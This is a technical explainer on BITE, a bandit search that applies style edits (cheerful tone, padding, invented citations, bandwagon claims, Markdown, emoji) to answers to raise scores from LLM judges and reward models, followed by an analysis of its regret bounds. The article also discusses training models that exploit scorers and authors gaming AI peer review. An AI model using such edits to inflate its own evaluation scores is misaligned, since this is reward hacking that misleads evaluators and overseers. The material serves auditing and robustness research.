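# Bandit search over meaning-preserving text edits for testing LLM judges and reward models

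## Judges, reward models and score-only testing

Bandit search over text edits tests the automated evaluators that score language models' writing. A tester changes an answer's wording, tone or layout while trying to preserve its content, then checks whether the score changes. A bandit algorithm, which chooses among options with initially unknown payoffs, picks each edit based on the scores so far. The main example is BITE ("bias exploration and exploitation"), which Yang, Hooi and colleagues introduced in *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026). They present it as an attack for inflating scores, but an auditor can run the same search to learn how much style alone can change an evaluator's scores.

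### LLM judges and reward models

An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model prompted to grade. It offers an alternative to human ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect for open-ended answers, and to older automatic metrics, which count overlapping words and need a reference answer that often doesn't exist. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its name and much of its early support. It compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with about 3,000 expert votes and 3,000 crowdsourced ones, and found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, roughly as often as people agreed with each other.

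In pairwise judging, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it reads a single answer and returns a score, on a scale such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 9. Comparing many models pairwise takes many judgments, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Pointwise judging takes fewer but can miss small differences between two good answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected its scores to shift more when the judge model changes. Yang and colleagues define a judge as assigning a probability to each possible score, so the same answer may get a 7 the first time and a 6 the second.

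Developers train a reward model specifically to score. They usually start from an existing language model and add a layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a question x and an answer y. Then they feed it pairs of answers in which one, y_a, is known to be preferred to the other, y_b. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, give the usual training loss for one such pair:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_a) - r(x, y_b)\big)$$

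Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training lowers the loss by pushing the preferred answer's score above the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it, and the scores have no natural zero. A one-point rise from a reward model is therefore not comparable with a one-point rise on a judge's 9-point scale.

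LLM judges and reward models overlap. Some newer reward models write out a verdict in words, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, classes the LLM judge as the most common of these "generative" reward models. *RightDiff* (2026) puts prompted judges in a separate family because they have had no task-specific training. This distinction is more useful to a tester because a reward model can pick up stylistic biases from its preference pairs, whereas those of an off-the-shelf judge come from its general training and its prompt.

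### What the scores decide

Chatbot leaderboards are the most visible use of LLM judges. On AlpacaEval, a judge compares each model's answers with those of a reference model, and the model's rank depends on its win rate. Wang and colleagues report a rise from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 as a substantial improvement in training, so a change of style that added five points would look the same as a research result.

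Judges also filter training data and help build new benchmarks. Reward models pick the best of several candidate answers, but their main use is in reinforcement learning, where they score the answers of a model in training and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. One common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the answers are about equally good, that division magnifies small differences in score, including those that come from style.

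Peer review of scientific papers is a newer and more tentative use. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a conference where three LLM reviewers read 253 complete submissions. A human expert then reviewed each of the 79 top-scoring papers, and the committee accepted 48. The other 174 submissions received no human expert review. AAAI, a large AI conference, has been more careful. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in full review for AAAI's 2026 meeting received one AI review, at under a dollar each. These reviews carried no scores or recommendations. AAAI has kept that rule for its 2027 meeting and leaves all decisions to people.

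### The logic of the test

A meaning-preserving edit changes an answer's wording, tone, length or format and is meant to keep its content the same. If the score changes when the content hasn't, the evaluator is responding to something other than content.

Zheng and colleagues ran an early version of this test on 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased items before the originals, so a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer above the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All three judges correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical.

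The inference holds only if the edit preserves meaning, which is not always so, and the score moves by more than it would on a plain repeat. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built the second condition into CALM, their test suite for LLM judges. They report a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit, and a consistency rate, the share that stay the same when the judge sees the original again. On factual questions, GPT-4-Turbo repeated 99.0% of its verdicts on the original, but only 65.3% stayed the same when an answer was given an emotional tone. On a second set of questions, 85.8% stayed the same after a change in whether answers carried a well-known model's name, and 85.6% stayed the same with no change, so there is no sign that the name mattered. Without the consistency rate, the 85.8% would have suggested a bias.

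### Known biases

Researchers have been cataloguing these effects since 2023, when Zheng and colleagues measured position bias by swapping the order of two similar answers. Claude-v1 kept its verdict 23.8% of the time and GPT-4 65.0%. They also found that judges favour longer answers, and suspected that judges favour their own output but had too little data to tell. CALM, published at ICLR in 2025, widened the list to 12 biases and tested six judges. Fake citations, claims of majority support and irrelevant details all changed verdicts, and no judge did best on every bias. Emotional language tended to hurt an answer, while extra length helped with some judges and hurt with others. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers its own list of 12 biases and reports that strong evaluators, including Claude-3.7-Sonnet and a recent Skywork reward model, remain highly susceptible to several. *A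 CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) reasonably warns that some biases may still be undocumented.

### Fixed tests and adaptive search

CALM applies a fixed set of changes chosen in advance, so the result of one change does not affect which comes next. *reWordBench* (2025) takes the same approach to reward models, whose accuracy at ranking pairs of answers drops after the changes, in many cases to below chance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reruns reWordBench's 28 transformations but cautions that some, such as converting text to audio and back, may not preserve meaning.

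*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) extends a list of seven known biases by studying the cases that a judge gets wrong. A second model proposes new biases that would explain the errors, and the method keeps those that raise the judge's error rate on separate test data. The final lists for seven open models each contained between 14 and 48 biases. Any rise in the error rate is enough to qualify, so some of the entries may be noise. The method learns which kinds of edit belong on the list, but not which edit to try next on a particular answer.

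Adaptive search uses the score from each edit to choose the next one, often building on the best-scoring version so far. A fixed test applies the same changes to every judge, so an auditor can compare failure rates across judges. An adaptive search instead gives the highest score it reached for one answer from one judge within its budget. If that score is high, the weakness is real, at least for that answer. If it isn't, the budget may have been too small. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that weak searches can make evaluators seem more robust than they are.

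### Who can get scores, and how many

A score query is one submission of a text to an evaluator, which returns only a score or verdict. The number of score queries available limits how much anyone can search.

The evaluator's owner can run as many queries as the hardware allows. Tamber and colleagues, testing models they ran themselves, scored 256 candidate texts at each step for up to 512 steps, or up to 131,072 queries for a single text. Yang and colleagues limited BITE to 25 rounds to imitate an outsider who pays for each call and runs into rate limits.

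A leaderboard entrant is that sort of outsider. If the questions and judging prompt are public, as they are for Zheng and colleagues' benchmark MT-bench, an entrant with access to the judge model can score different versions privately and submit only the best one, so the organisers would see a single entry.

Authors who face an automated reviewer usually get far fewer tries. The clearest real case is in *AiraXiv* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a publishing platform that handled submissions for a 2025 conference on AI scientists. AI reviews came back in 10.3 hours on average, and authors could revise and resubmit. At that pace, 25 queries made one after another would take nearly eleven days. About 19.3% of submissions received an update, and the later versions generally scored higher. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign of better papers. They may be right, but the scores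 alone can't show whether a paper improved or just suited the reviewers better. Authors could get scores faster from a public reviewer, though edits tuned to this stand-in may not work on the real one. Jiang and Ng, in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, describe a free service designed for repeated resubmission, which shows a score from 1 to 10 only when the author names ICLR as the target venue. Its scores correlate with a human reviewer's at 0.42, against 0.41 between two humans. AAAI's AI review contains no score, so score-based search hardly applies there. AAAI's rules for 2027 also list "cosmetic rewrites" of one paper, submitted in parallel to improve the chance of acceptance, among the offences it can punish.

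A model in training is the heaviest user of a scorer because it gets a score for every answer it samples. Tamber and colleagues treat such a model as an adaptive adversary. It can exploit the scorer without any intent to cheat, because each update reinforces whatever scored well. It also doesn't have to preserve an answer's meaning, so it can find weaknesses that a search over style would miss.

### Why testers work from scores alone

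A tester with full access to a model could compute a gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would raise the score. HotFlip, one of the methods that Tamber and colleagues used, swaps individual tokens (words or pieces of words) for others that the gradient marks as promising. Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, but the company that runs a commercial judge keeps these private and returns only text, so an entrant or an author can't use this method. Even the owner of an open model may find gradients awkward here, because they point towards single-token swaps, and an edit like "make this more cheerful" rewrites the whole answer. The remaining option is to try an edit and look at the score.

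### The bandit problem

A gambler with 25 coins faces eight slot machines, each with its own unknown average payout. Spending every coin on the first machine that pays could mean missing a better one, but spreading the coins evenly wastes most of them on poor machines. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", the old name for a slot machine, and they call each option an arm.

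In BITE, the arms are eight types of edit: a more cheerful tone, padding, appeals to authority, claims that most people agree, interesting digressions, Markdown formatting, JSON structure and emoji. Several of these add statements to the answer, which is one reason to doubt that they preserve its meaning. The payoff is the change in the judge's score after the edit, called the gain here because the usual bandit term, reward, could be confused with reward models. Twenty-five tries spread evenly over eight arms would give each arm about three, which is little data for an average when the judge's scores are noisy. BITE also often applies a new edit to an answer it has already edited. There are 512 possible sequences of three edits, far more than 25 tries could cover.

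The slot-machine picture leaves out that the best edit depends on the text being edited. An emoji might raise the score of a chatty travel tip but lower the score of a proof. BITE therefore treats the task as a contextual bandit, in which the algorithm receives a description of the situation before it chooses. Here the description is a vector of numbers that encodes the question and the current answer. The selection rule, LinUCB, estimates each edit's gain as a linear function of that vector and adds a bonus for edits it has rarely tried. Using this rule, Yang and colleagues raised the scores given by all five judges they tested.

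## How an upper-confidence-bound rule chooses the next edit

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, such as LinUCB, treats each edit as an arm of the bandit. It adds the edit's estimated gain to a bonus that is larger for edits with fewer tries, then picks the edit with the highest total. The rule therefore favors edits that have raised the score so far and edits that have had too few tries for a tester to judge.

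### UCB without context

The simplest version ignores the text and looks only at past gains. In UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed, the tester tries every arm once and from then on picks the arm b with the largest value of

$$\bar r_b + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_b}}$$

Here r̄_b is the average gain from arm b so far, n_b is the number of times the tester has tried b, and t is the number of tries across all arms. The bonus for b shrinks each time the tester tries b and grows slightly each time the tester tries another arm, so the rule eventually returns to every arm. Cesa-Bianchi's *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* credits the basic policy to Agrawal's 1995 work.

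The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For gains between 0 and 1, the average of n independent gains falls short of the true mean by c or more with probability at most e^(−2nc²). Setting c equal to the bonus makes this bound t^(−4). After ten tries (t = 10), the chance that such an average plus its bonus lies below the arm's true mean is at most 1 in 10,000. Auer and colleagues used this to prove that regret, the total gain lost by not always choosing the best arm, grows only logarithmically with the number of tries.

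That much caution is a poor fit for a budget of 25 rounds. A gain on a 9-point scale can be anything from −8 to +8, so a tester has to rescale this 16-point range to the interval from 0 to 1 before using UCB1. At t = 25, an arm with two tries has a bonus of 1.79 and an arm with three tries has a bonus of 1.46. The difference of 0.33 equals more than five points of judge score, so the arm with three tries would need an average gain that much higher than its rival's to get a fourth try before the rival got its third. In practice, UCB1 would rotate through the edits almost regardless of the judge's scores.

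A smaller bonus avoids this. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) uses a bonus of α/√n_b in its context-free baseline. The user sets α, and a larger α means more exploration.

### LinUCB

The same paper introduced LinUCB, the rule that BITE uses. Li and colleagues wanted to choose which news story to feature on Yahoo's front page, and they counted a click as the gain. The best story depended on the visitor, so a single average for each story would have ignored useful differences between visitors.

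LinUCB instead lets an arm's expected gain depend on the context x, a list of d numbers. Each arm b has its own list of d coefficients, θ_b. To predict the gain, LinUCB multiplies each number in x by the matching coefficient and adds up the results, which gives x·θ_b. The true coefficients are unknown, so it works with an estimate, θ̂_b, and picks the arm with the largest value of

$$x^\top\hat\theta_b + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_b^{-1}x}$$

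After trying arm b in context x and seeing a gain of r, it makes three updates for that arm and leaves the others alone:

$$A_b \leftarrow A_b + xx^\top,\qquad v_b \leftarrow v_b + r\,x,\qquad \hat\theta_b \leftarrow A_b^{-1}v_b$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the context written as a column, and xᵀ is the same list written as a row, so xᵀθ̂_b is the single number x·θ̂_b.
- xxᵀ is a d-by-d table holding the product of every pair of numbers in x.
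- A_b is a d-by-d matrix that records the contexts in which arm b has had its tries. It starts as the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and A_b⁻¹ is its inverse.
- v_b is a list of d numbers that starts at zero. It adds up the contexts in which b had its tries, each multiplied by the gain that followed.
- α ≥ 0 sets the size of the bonus, as before.

These updates carry out ridge regression. The estimate θ̂_b minimises the sum of the squared errors in the predicted gains plus the sum of the squared coefficients. The second term, the penalty, is important in BITE because x has 384 numbers and each edit gets only about three tries, so infinitely many choices of θ_b would fit the observed gains perfectly. The penalty keeps the coefficients small, which also pulls every prediction towards zero.

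The square root measures how little arm b has been tried in contexts like x, so it is small after several such tries. Li and colleagues also give a Bayesian reading, in which the root is the standard deviation of the predicted gain and α is the number of standard deviations LinUCB adds to that prediction.

Their confidence bound uses α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), where δ is the acceptable chance that the bound fails. A 5% chance gives α = 2.36. They warn that this value can be larger than necessary, and they tuned α on a separate day of traffic with about 4.7 million events. The click rate during learning often rose and then fell as α increased, because the system missed good stories when it explored too little and wasted visits on poor ones when it explored too much. Yang and colleagues don't report the α they used for BITE, so another team can't reproduce its balance of exploration and exploitation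 from the paper alone.

The formula for the bonus uses the contexts and how often each arm has been tried, but not the gains. The bonus would therefore fall even if the judge returned random numbers. This weakens one piece of evidence for BITE. Yang and colleagues report that the bonus falls steadily over the 25 rounds in every setting, and they call this "direct and unambiguous evidence" that the agent is learning. It would be better evidence of learning if the later choices brought larger gains than choices made without using the scores.

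### BITE round by round

BITE searches for one question and one starting answer at a time. It gets a score for the starting answer and places the two in a pool. Each of the 25 rounds then has seven steps:

1. BITE draws one answer from the pool at random, with equal chances for each.
2. An embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns the question and that answer into 384 numbers. These are the context x.
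3. LinUCB calculates its estimate plus bonus for each of the eight edit types and picks the highest.
4. A helper language model, Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B, rewrites the answer using that edit.
5. The judge scores the new version.
6. BITE subtracts the earlier version's score from the new score. The difference is the gain r, which goes into the updates for the chosen edit.
7. The new version joins the pool. If the pool now holds more than three answers, BITE removes the one with the lowest score.

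The first edit always applies to the original answer, since nothing else is in the pool. From the third round on, the original can drop out. The highest-scoring answer always stays in the pool, so the search returns the best answer there at the end. Once the pool is full, BITE edits its top answer in only about a third of the rounds. This keeps the search from relying on one sequence of edits, but it uses many queries on weaker versions.

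In step 6, BITE saves a query to the judge by looking up the earlier version's score, but this also preserves scores that are too high by chance. If a noisy judge scores an answer one point too high, that answer is likely to stay in the pool, and every edit BITE applies to it will seem about a point worse than it is.

A pointwise search needs 26 scores, counting the one for the starting answer. For pairwise judging, BITE compares each version with a fixed reference answer from GPT-4o and turns the verdict into a number. On AlpacaEval a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, while Arena-Hard, another chatbot benchmark, has five possible verdicts, scored from −2 to +2. BITE runs each comparison in both orders and averages the results, which brings the total to 52 judge calls. On AlpacaEval the average can only be −1, 0 or +1, so an edit can make the judge somewhat more favourable without raising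 the score.

Changing the helper model had only a small effect. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, Yang and colleagues replaced Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B with GPT-4.1-Nano, and the average pointwise improvement rose from 2.69 to 2.87.

### The eight edit types

Yang and colleagues collected their arms from earlier studies of judge bias:

- Sentiment gives the answer a cheerful tone at about the same length.
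- Authority adds a citation to an invented book.
- Verbosity adds sentences that repeat what the answer already says.
- Bandwagon adds a claim that most people, or most earlier evaluators, approve of the answer.
- Distraction works in a detail that is loosely related but irrelevant.
- Markdown adds one or two kinds of formatting, such as bold text or a header.
- JSON recasts the answer as labelled fields in a data structure.
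- Emoji adds an emoji.

They left out biases that would require changing an answer's logic, such as a judge's tendency to overlook fallacies, and social biases such as gender bias. The list is easy to change because LinUCB identifies each arm only by a label, not by what the edit does. An auditor who wants to test style alone could drop the authority and bandwagon edits, which add false statements, and run the same rule with the remaining six arms, which would also leave more tries for each.

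Some edits can raise the score only once. Adding Markdown may help a plain answer, but adding it again helps less. The scale also limits gains, since an answer that scores 8 out of a maximum of 9 can gain at most one point from any edit. BITE's context includes neither the current score nor a list of the edits already made. The embedding may reflect some of the formatting, but LinUCB gets no direct information about whether an answer has little room to improve.

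### A worked example

The formulas are easier to follow with three arms and a context that never changes. Suppose that x has length 1, meaning that its squared entries add up to 1, and that α = 1. After n tries of arm b, A_b is the identity matrix plus n copies of xxᵀ. Multiplying this matrix by x gives (n + 1)x, so A_b⁻¹x = x/(n + 1). The whole rule then reduces to

$$\frac{\text{sum of the arm's gains}}{n+1} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

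An untried arm has an estimate of 0 and a bonus of 1, so all three arms start at 1.00. Suppose the first tie goes to verbosity and the next to Markdown. The table shows each arm's total after every round.

| Round | Edit chosen | Gain | Verbosity | Markdown | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Verbosity | 1 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Verbosity | 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
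| 3 | Markdown | 2 | 0.91 | 1.71 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Markdown | 0 | 0.91 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Markdown | 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After its first try, verbosity has an estimate of 1/2 and a bonus of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, for a total of 1.21. This is higher than the total for any untried edit, so LinUCB tries verbosity again. The second try gains no points, and the total drops to 1/3 + 1/√3 ≈ 0.91. LinUCB then tries markdown, which gains two points. Markdown keeps the highest total for two more rounds, although neither round gains any points. After round 5, its estimate of 0.5 and bonus of 0.5 add up to 1, which ties with the total for the untried emoji edit.

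UCB1 would have tried the emoji edit by round 3, but LinUCB doesn't have to try every edit once. With α = 1, an edit that gains more than 0.59 points on its first try ranks above every untried edit. LinUCB can therefore use much of a small budget on one edit after a single lucky result. If an edit gains three points on its first try and nothing after that, LinUCB tries it five times, a fifth of BITE's rounds, before moving on to an untried edit.

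At α = 2, the rule repeats an edit immediately only if its first gain exceeds 1.17 points. If the judge returns whole numbers, a one-point gain is enough for a repeat at α = 1, but α = 2 requires at least two points. With eight arms and 25 rounds, that difference could determine whether the rule tries some edits at all.

The right α also depends on the units of the score. Multiplying every gain by ten multiplies the estimates by ten but leaves the bonus unchanged, so the rule explores less. An α that suits a 9-point scale may explore too much with pairwise verdicts, where gains are smaller. For a reward model, whose scores have no standard unit, the same α could produce almost pure exploration or almost none. A simple remedy is to divide every gain by the typical spread of that model's scores before the search starts, and to report both the divisor and α.

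### Why context matters little within one question

Li and colleagues point out that a contextual bandit with the same arms and the same context in every round is an ordinary bandit. In the worked example, x drops out of the formula, which leaves a rule close to their context-free one, with n + 1 in place of n.

BITE's contexts are similar throughout a search because the question stays the same and every answer in the pool descends from the same original. Yang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between starting and final answers, using the same embedding model that supplies BITE's contexts, and found averages of 0.916 on AlpacaEval and 0.906 on Arena-Hard. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The paper presents these figures as evidence that the edits preserve meaning, but they also suggest that the context changes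 little during a search. The context also includes the unchanged question, which should make the vectors even more similar.

Suppose BITE tries Markdown on one answer, gains two points, and then draws a different answer whose unit-length context has a similarity of 0.91 to the first answer's. With α = 1, Markdown's total for the second answer is 1.68. It would have been 1.71 if the contexts had been identical, so LinUCB barely distinguishes between the two answers.

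The effect is clearer when an edit helps one version of an answer and hurts another. Suppose that adding an emoji gains one point in the first context and loses one point in the second. After seeing both results, LinUCB predicts a gain of about 0.08 in the first context and a loss of about 0.08 in the second, close to what it would predict for an edit that does nothing. The two context vectors differ so little that fitting the true gains would take large coefficients, which the ridge penalty discourages. Some answers move further than the average, since the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13, but even at a similarity of 0.7, the predictions would be only about 0.23 in each direction.

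More rounds could help if they covered questions as different as a travel tip and a proof, whose embeddings should be far apart. But BITE's published algorithm can't learn from such contrasts because it discards what it has learned about the judge at the start of each question, resetting every A_b to the identity matrix and every v_b to zero.

That is hard to reconcile with the paper's case study of automated peer review, in which Yang and colleagues imagine an author who meets the same judge across several venues or submission cycles, often enough to learn its biases. To benefit, the author would have to keep the A_b and v_b from earlier submissions. Anyone who runs the released code should therefore check whether it creates a new LinUCB model for each question. If it does, the results describe an outsider who starts with no knowledge of the judge and has 25 rounds. If the model persists,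 later questions benefit from queries made on earlier ones, and the figure of 25 understates how many queries the results required.

Cho, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation*, tested a bandit whose context does vary. Their system rewrites a user's question before a language model answers it, to reduce false answers. It chooses among five rewriting styles using 17 yes-or-no features of the question, such as whether it contains a negation, and receives about 1,050 questions per dataset. With the features, Thompson sampling, an alternative to UCB, beat the unrewritten question 87.5% of the time, and LinUCB did so 86.9% of the time. Without them, Thompson sampling fell to 81.7%, but EXP3, a rule that makes few assumptions about how payoffs behave, reached 86.5%. Switching from Thompson sampling to EXP3 without features therefore gave most of the benefit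 of adding context.

The Yahoo experiment had a similar result. Li and colleagues reported click rates as multiples of the rate from random choice. With all the training data, LinUCB reached 1.795 and UCB without context reached 1.594. With 1% of the data, the figures were 1.382 and 1.354, so LinUCB lost most of its advantage. Each context had six numbers, compared with 384 in BITE, and the full evaluation set held about 36 million events.

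Two of their variants suggest better designs for an auditor with many questions. One sorted visitors into five groups and ran a separate context-free UCB in each. With all the data it reached 1.781, almost the same as LinUCB. An auditor could sort questions into a few types, such as factual questions, coding and advice, and carry one set of averages for each type from question to question. The other variant shared some coefficients across arms, so a result from one arm also updated the estimates for the others. With 1% of the data it reached 1.482, well above standard LinUCB. For text edits, the answer's current score would be a natural shared feature, because a high score leaves less room for any edit to raise it.

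### Other selection rules

Choosing edits at random needs no model, and Yang and colleagues include it as a baseline. Epsilon-greedy, a slightly more sophisticated rule, usually picks the arm with the best average but picks a random arm with a small probability ε. At ε = 0.1, a 25-round search would make two or three random choices, which might well go to edits that have already failed several times.

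The evidence on epsilon-greedy is mixed. In simulations of 100,000 plays, Auer and colleagues found that a version that lowers ε over time nearly always did best when tuned to the problem. With poor tuning it quickly got worse, and no single setting worked well everywhere. On the Yahoo data, epsilon-greedy and UCB without context did equally well when data were plentiful. With 1% of the data, UCB's click rate was 9.7% higher. The 1% test is closer to an auditor's situation, though it still used far more than 25 rounds.

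Thompson sampling replaces the bonus with a random draw. For each arm, it draws a plausible gain from a probability distribution that reflects the results so far, then picks the arm with the highest draw. In the worked example after round 5, the distributions could be normal, with means of 0.33 for verbosity, 0.5 for Markdown and 0 for emoji, and standard deviations of 0.58, 0.5 and 1. Any of the three edits could then be picked next. This randomness is useful when a tester sends several queries at once. Given the same answer and no new scores, LinUCB would pick the same edit each time unless there was a tie, while Thompson sampling would vary its choices. *No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing tool for AI agents that uses Thompson sampling to choose among families of text rewrites. In the comparison by Cho and colleagues, Thompson sampling finished less than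 a percentage point ahead of LinUCB, which is too small a difference to settle which method is better for judges.

All these rules assume that an arm's typical gain in a given context stays the same. Variants that discount old results suit a judge that changes during the search, but they leave even less data for each estimate.

In each round of a duelling bandit, the rule picks two arms, the judge compares the two resulting answers directly, and the rule receives only the winner. This can detect preferences that BITE misses because it compares answers with a fixed reference. If an answer loses to the reference both before and after an edit, BITE records a gain of zero, although the judge might clearly prefer the edited version in a direct comparison. However, duel results don't show how much an edit would raise a model's win rate on AlpacaEval.

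## What the regret guarantees say at realistic query budgets

Yang and colleagues prove an upper limit on LinUCB's regret, the total gain it loses by not always choosing the best edit. At BITE's budget of 25 rounds, that limit is higher than the largest possible regret, so even a rule that always picked the worst edit would satisfy it. They call BITE "provably robust" to judges whose scores don't fit the linear model, but the evidence for BITE at this budget comes from their experiments.

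### Regret in a linear bandit

The theorem adapts a result that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011). In their setting, each round t offers a set of options D_t, and a vector of d numbers describes each option. The learner picks one, X_t, and sees a gain of

$$Y_t = X_t^\top\theta^* + \eta_t$$

where θ* is an unknown vector of coefficients and η_t is noise. The regret after T rounds is

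$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_{x\in D_t}x^\top\theta^*-X_t^\top\theta^*\Big)$$

The formula compares each choice with the best option in the same round and leaves out the noise, so regret measures the quality of the choices rather than luck. If a search has a regret of 10 points after 25 rounds, its choices were on average 0.4 points worse than the best available.

The result needs four assumptions:

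- The expected gain is exactly linear in the description of the option.
- The coefficients θ* stay the same throughout, and their length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most S.
- The descriptions have length at most L.
- The noise averages zero whatever happened in earlier rounds, and large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Noise that always stays within an interval of width 2R qualifies.

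Under these assumptions, regret is at most of order d√T with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round is therefore at most of order d/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this bound.

A better algorithm could improve on this only to a limited extent. *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2011) proves a lower bound of order √(dT) for contextual bandits of this kind, where d is the number of values in the context and T is the number of rounds. This is smaller than T only when T exceeds d, so a worst-case guarantee is informative only beyond that point. In the worst case, each new context could be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and the earlier results would then reveal nothing about it. BITE has d = 384 and T = 25.

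### Why confidence ellipsoids give √T

The proof constructs an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) around the estimated coefficients that, with high probability, contains the true coefficients in every round. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions the learner has tried often and wide in the others. Its width in direction x is proportional to √(xᵀA⁻¹x), which also appears in LinUCB's bonus.

Suppose the ellipsoid contains θ* and α is large enough for the bonus to cover the possible error. Then each option's estimate plus bonus is at least its true expected gain. LinUCB picks the option with the highest total, so that total is at least the best option's true expected gain. The chosen option's true expected gain is below its total by at most twice its bonus, so the regret in one round is at most twice that bonus.

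Bonuses can't stay large, because each try narrows the ellipsoid in the direction tried. Over T rounds, the squared widths add up to at most about 2d ln T. For a given sum of squares, the sum of the widths is largest when they are all equal, so it is at most about √(T × 2d ln T). Each bonus is a width multiplied by α, which has to grow roughly as √d, so the bound on the sum of the bonuses grows roughly as d√T.

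The hard part is showing that the ellipsoid contains θ*, because the choice of which edit to try depends on noise in earlier scores. An edit with a lucky first score gets more tries than an equally good edit with an unlucky one, so the results are not independent samples. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list Li and colleagues' Yahoo paper among several that made a mistake on this point, so setting α = 2.36 from that paper's formula may not keep the chance of failure to 5%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' 2011 proof instead uses a "self-normalised" inequality, which bounds the accumulated noise relative to the contexts tried so far and holds however the choices depend on past results.

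### BITE's theorem

Yang and colleagues make two changes to this result. Each of the K edits has its own coefficients θ_b, and the judge may depart from the linear model. The gain in round t, after edit b_t in context x_t, is

$$y_t = x_t^\top\theta_{b_t} + m_t(b_t) + \eta_t$$

Here m_t(b_t) is the misspecification, the part of the true gain that the linear model can't represent. The number ζ is an upper limit on its typical size, calculated as the root mean square over the T rounds. Theorem 5.1 assumes contexts of length at most 1 and gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, a regret of order

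$$dK\sqrt{T}+\zeta\,dK\,T$$

with logarithms left out. The proof has six steps:

1. Join the eight sets of coefficients into one vector of dK numbers. The error in the estimate of this vector then has three sources: noise, misspecification and the ridge penalty's pull towards zero.
2. Limit the noise part with the self-normalised inequality.
3. Limit the misspecification part by assuming that all the errors push in the most harmful direction. This part grows as ζ√T.
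4. Add the parts to get one multiplier, α, such that α times the width covers the prediction error for every edit in every context.
5. Conclude, as before, that a round costs at most twice the chosen edit's bonus.
6. Add up the bonuses, which brings in another factor of √T.

The √T factors from steps 3 and 6 multiply to T, so if ζ is above zero, the bound on the average loss per round never falls to zero, no matter how many queries the tester makes.

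The guarantee also applies only if LinUCB runs with the α from step 4:

$$\alpha=R\sqrt{dK\ln(1+T)+2\ln\tfrac1\delta}+S+\zeta\sqrt{T}\sqrt{2dK\ln(1+T)}$$

This formula contains ζ, so the tester must know how non-linear the judge is before the search starts. BITE has no step that estimates ζ.

Another weakness is that the theorem measures regret using the linear predictions x·θ_b, not the judge's scores. The average behind ζ covers only the edits that LinUCB chose. Suppose the linear model assigns no gain to an emoji, the judge would have added two points for one, and LinUCB never tries it. The tester loses two points in each such round, but neither the regret nor ζ includes that loss. A guarantee about the judge's scores would need a limit on the linear model's error for every edit. If that limit were ε, the true regret could exceed the linear regret by up to 2εT.

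The lucky scores that BITE's pool keeps also break the noise assumption, because they make later gains too low on average. Counting this error as misspecification would put ζ above zero even for a judge that fits the linear model perfectly.

### The bound at 25 rounds

With d = 384, K = 8 and T = 25, the expression dK√T equals 3,072 × 5 = 15,360. That figure leaves out constants and has no units, so a fair test should use the full inequality.

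If the context has length 1 and the coefficients have length at most S, the predicted gain lies between −S and S. Regret is therefore at most 2S in one round and 50S over 25 rounds.

The sharpest version of the bound in the proof uses the determinant of the matrix that joins the eight A_b. The determinant measures how much the tries have shrunk the ellipsoid. Its logarithm is at most

$$dK\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{dK}\Big)=3072\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{25}{3072}\Big)\approx 24.9$$

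With ζ = 0, the regret is then at most

$$2\sqrt{2\times 24.9\times 25}\,\Big(S+R\sqrt{24.9+2\ln\tfrac1\delta}\Big)\approx 70.6\,S+70.6\,R\sqrt{24.9+2\ln\tfrac1\delta}$$

Even for a judge with no noise and a perfectly linear response, the bound is 70.6S, about 40% above the ceiling of 50S.

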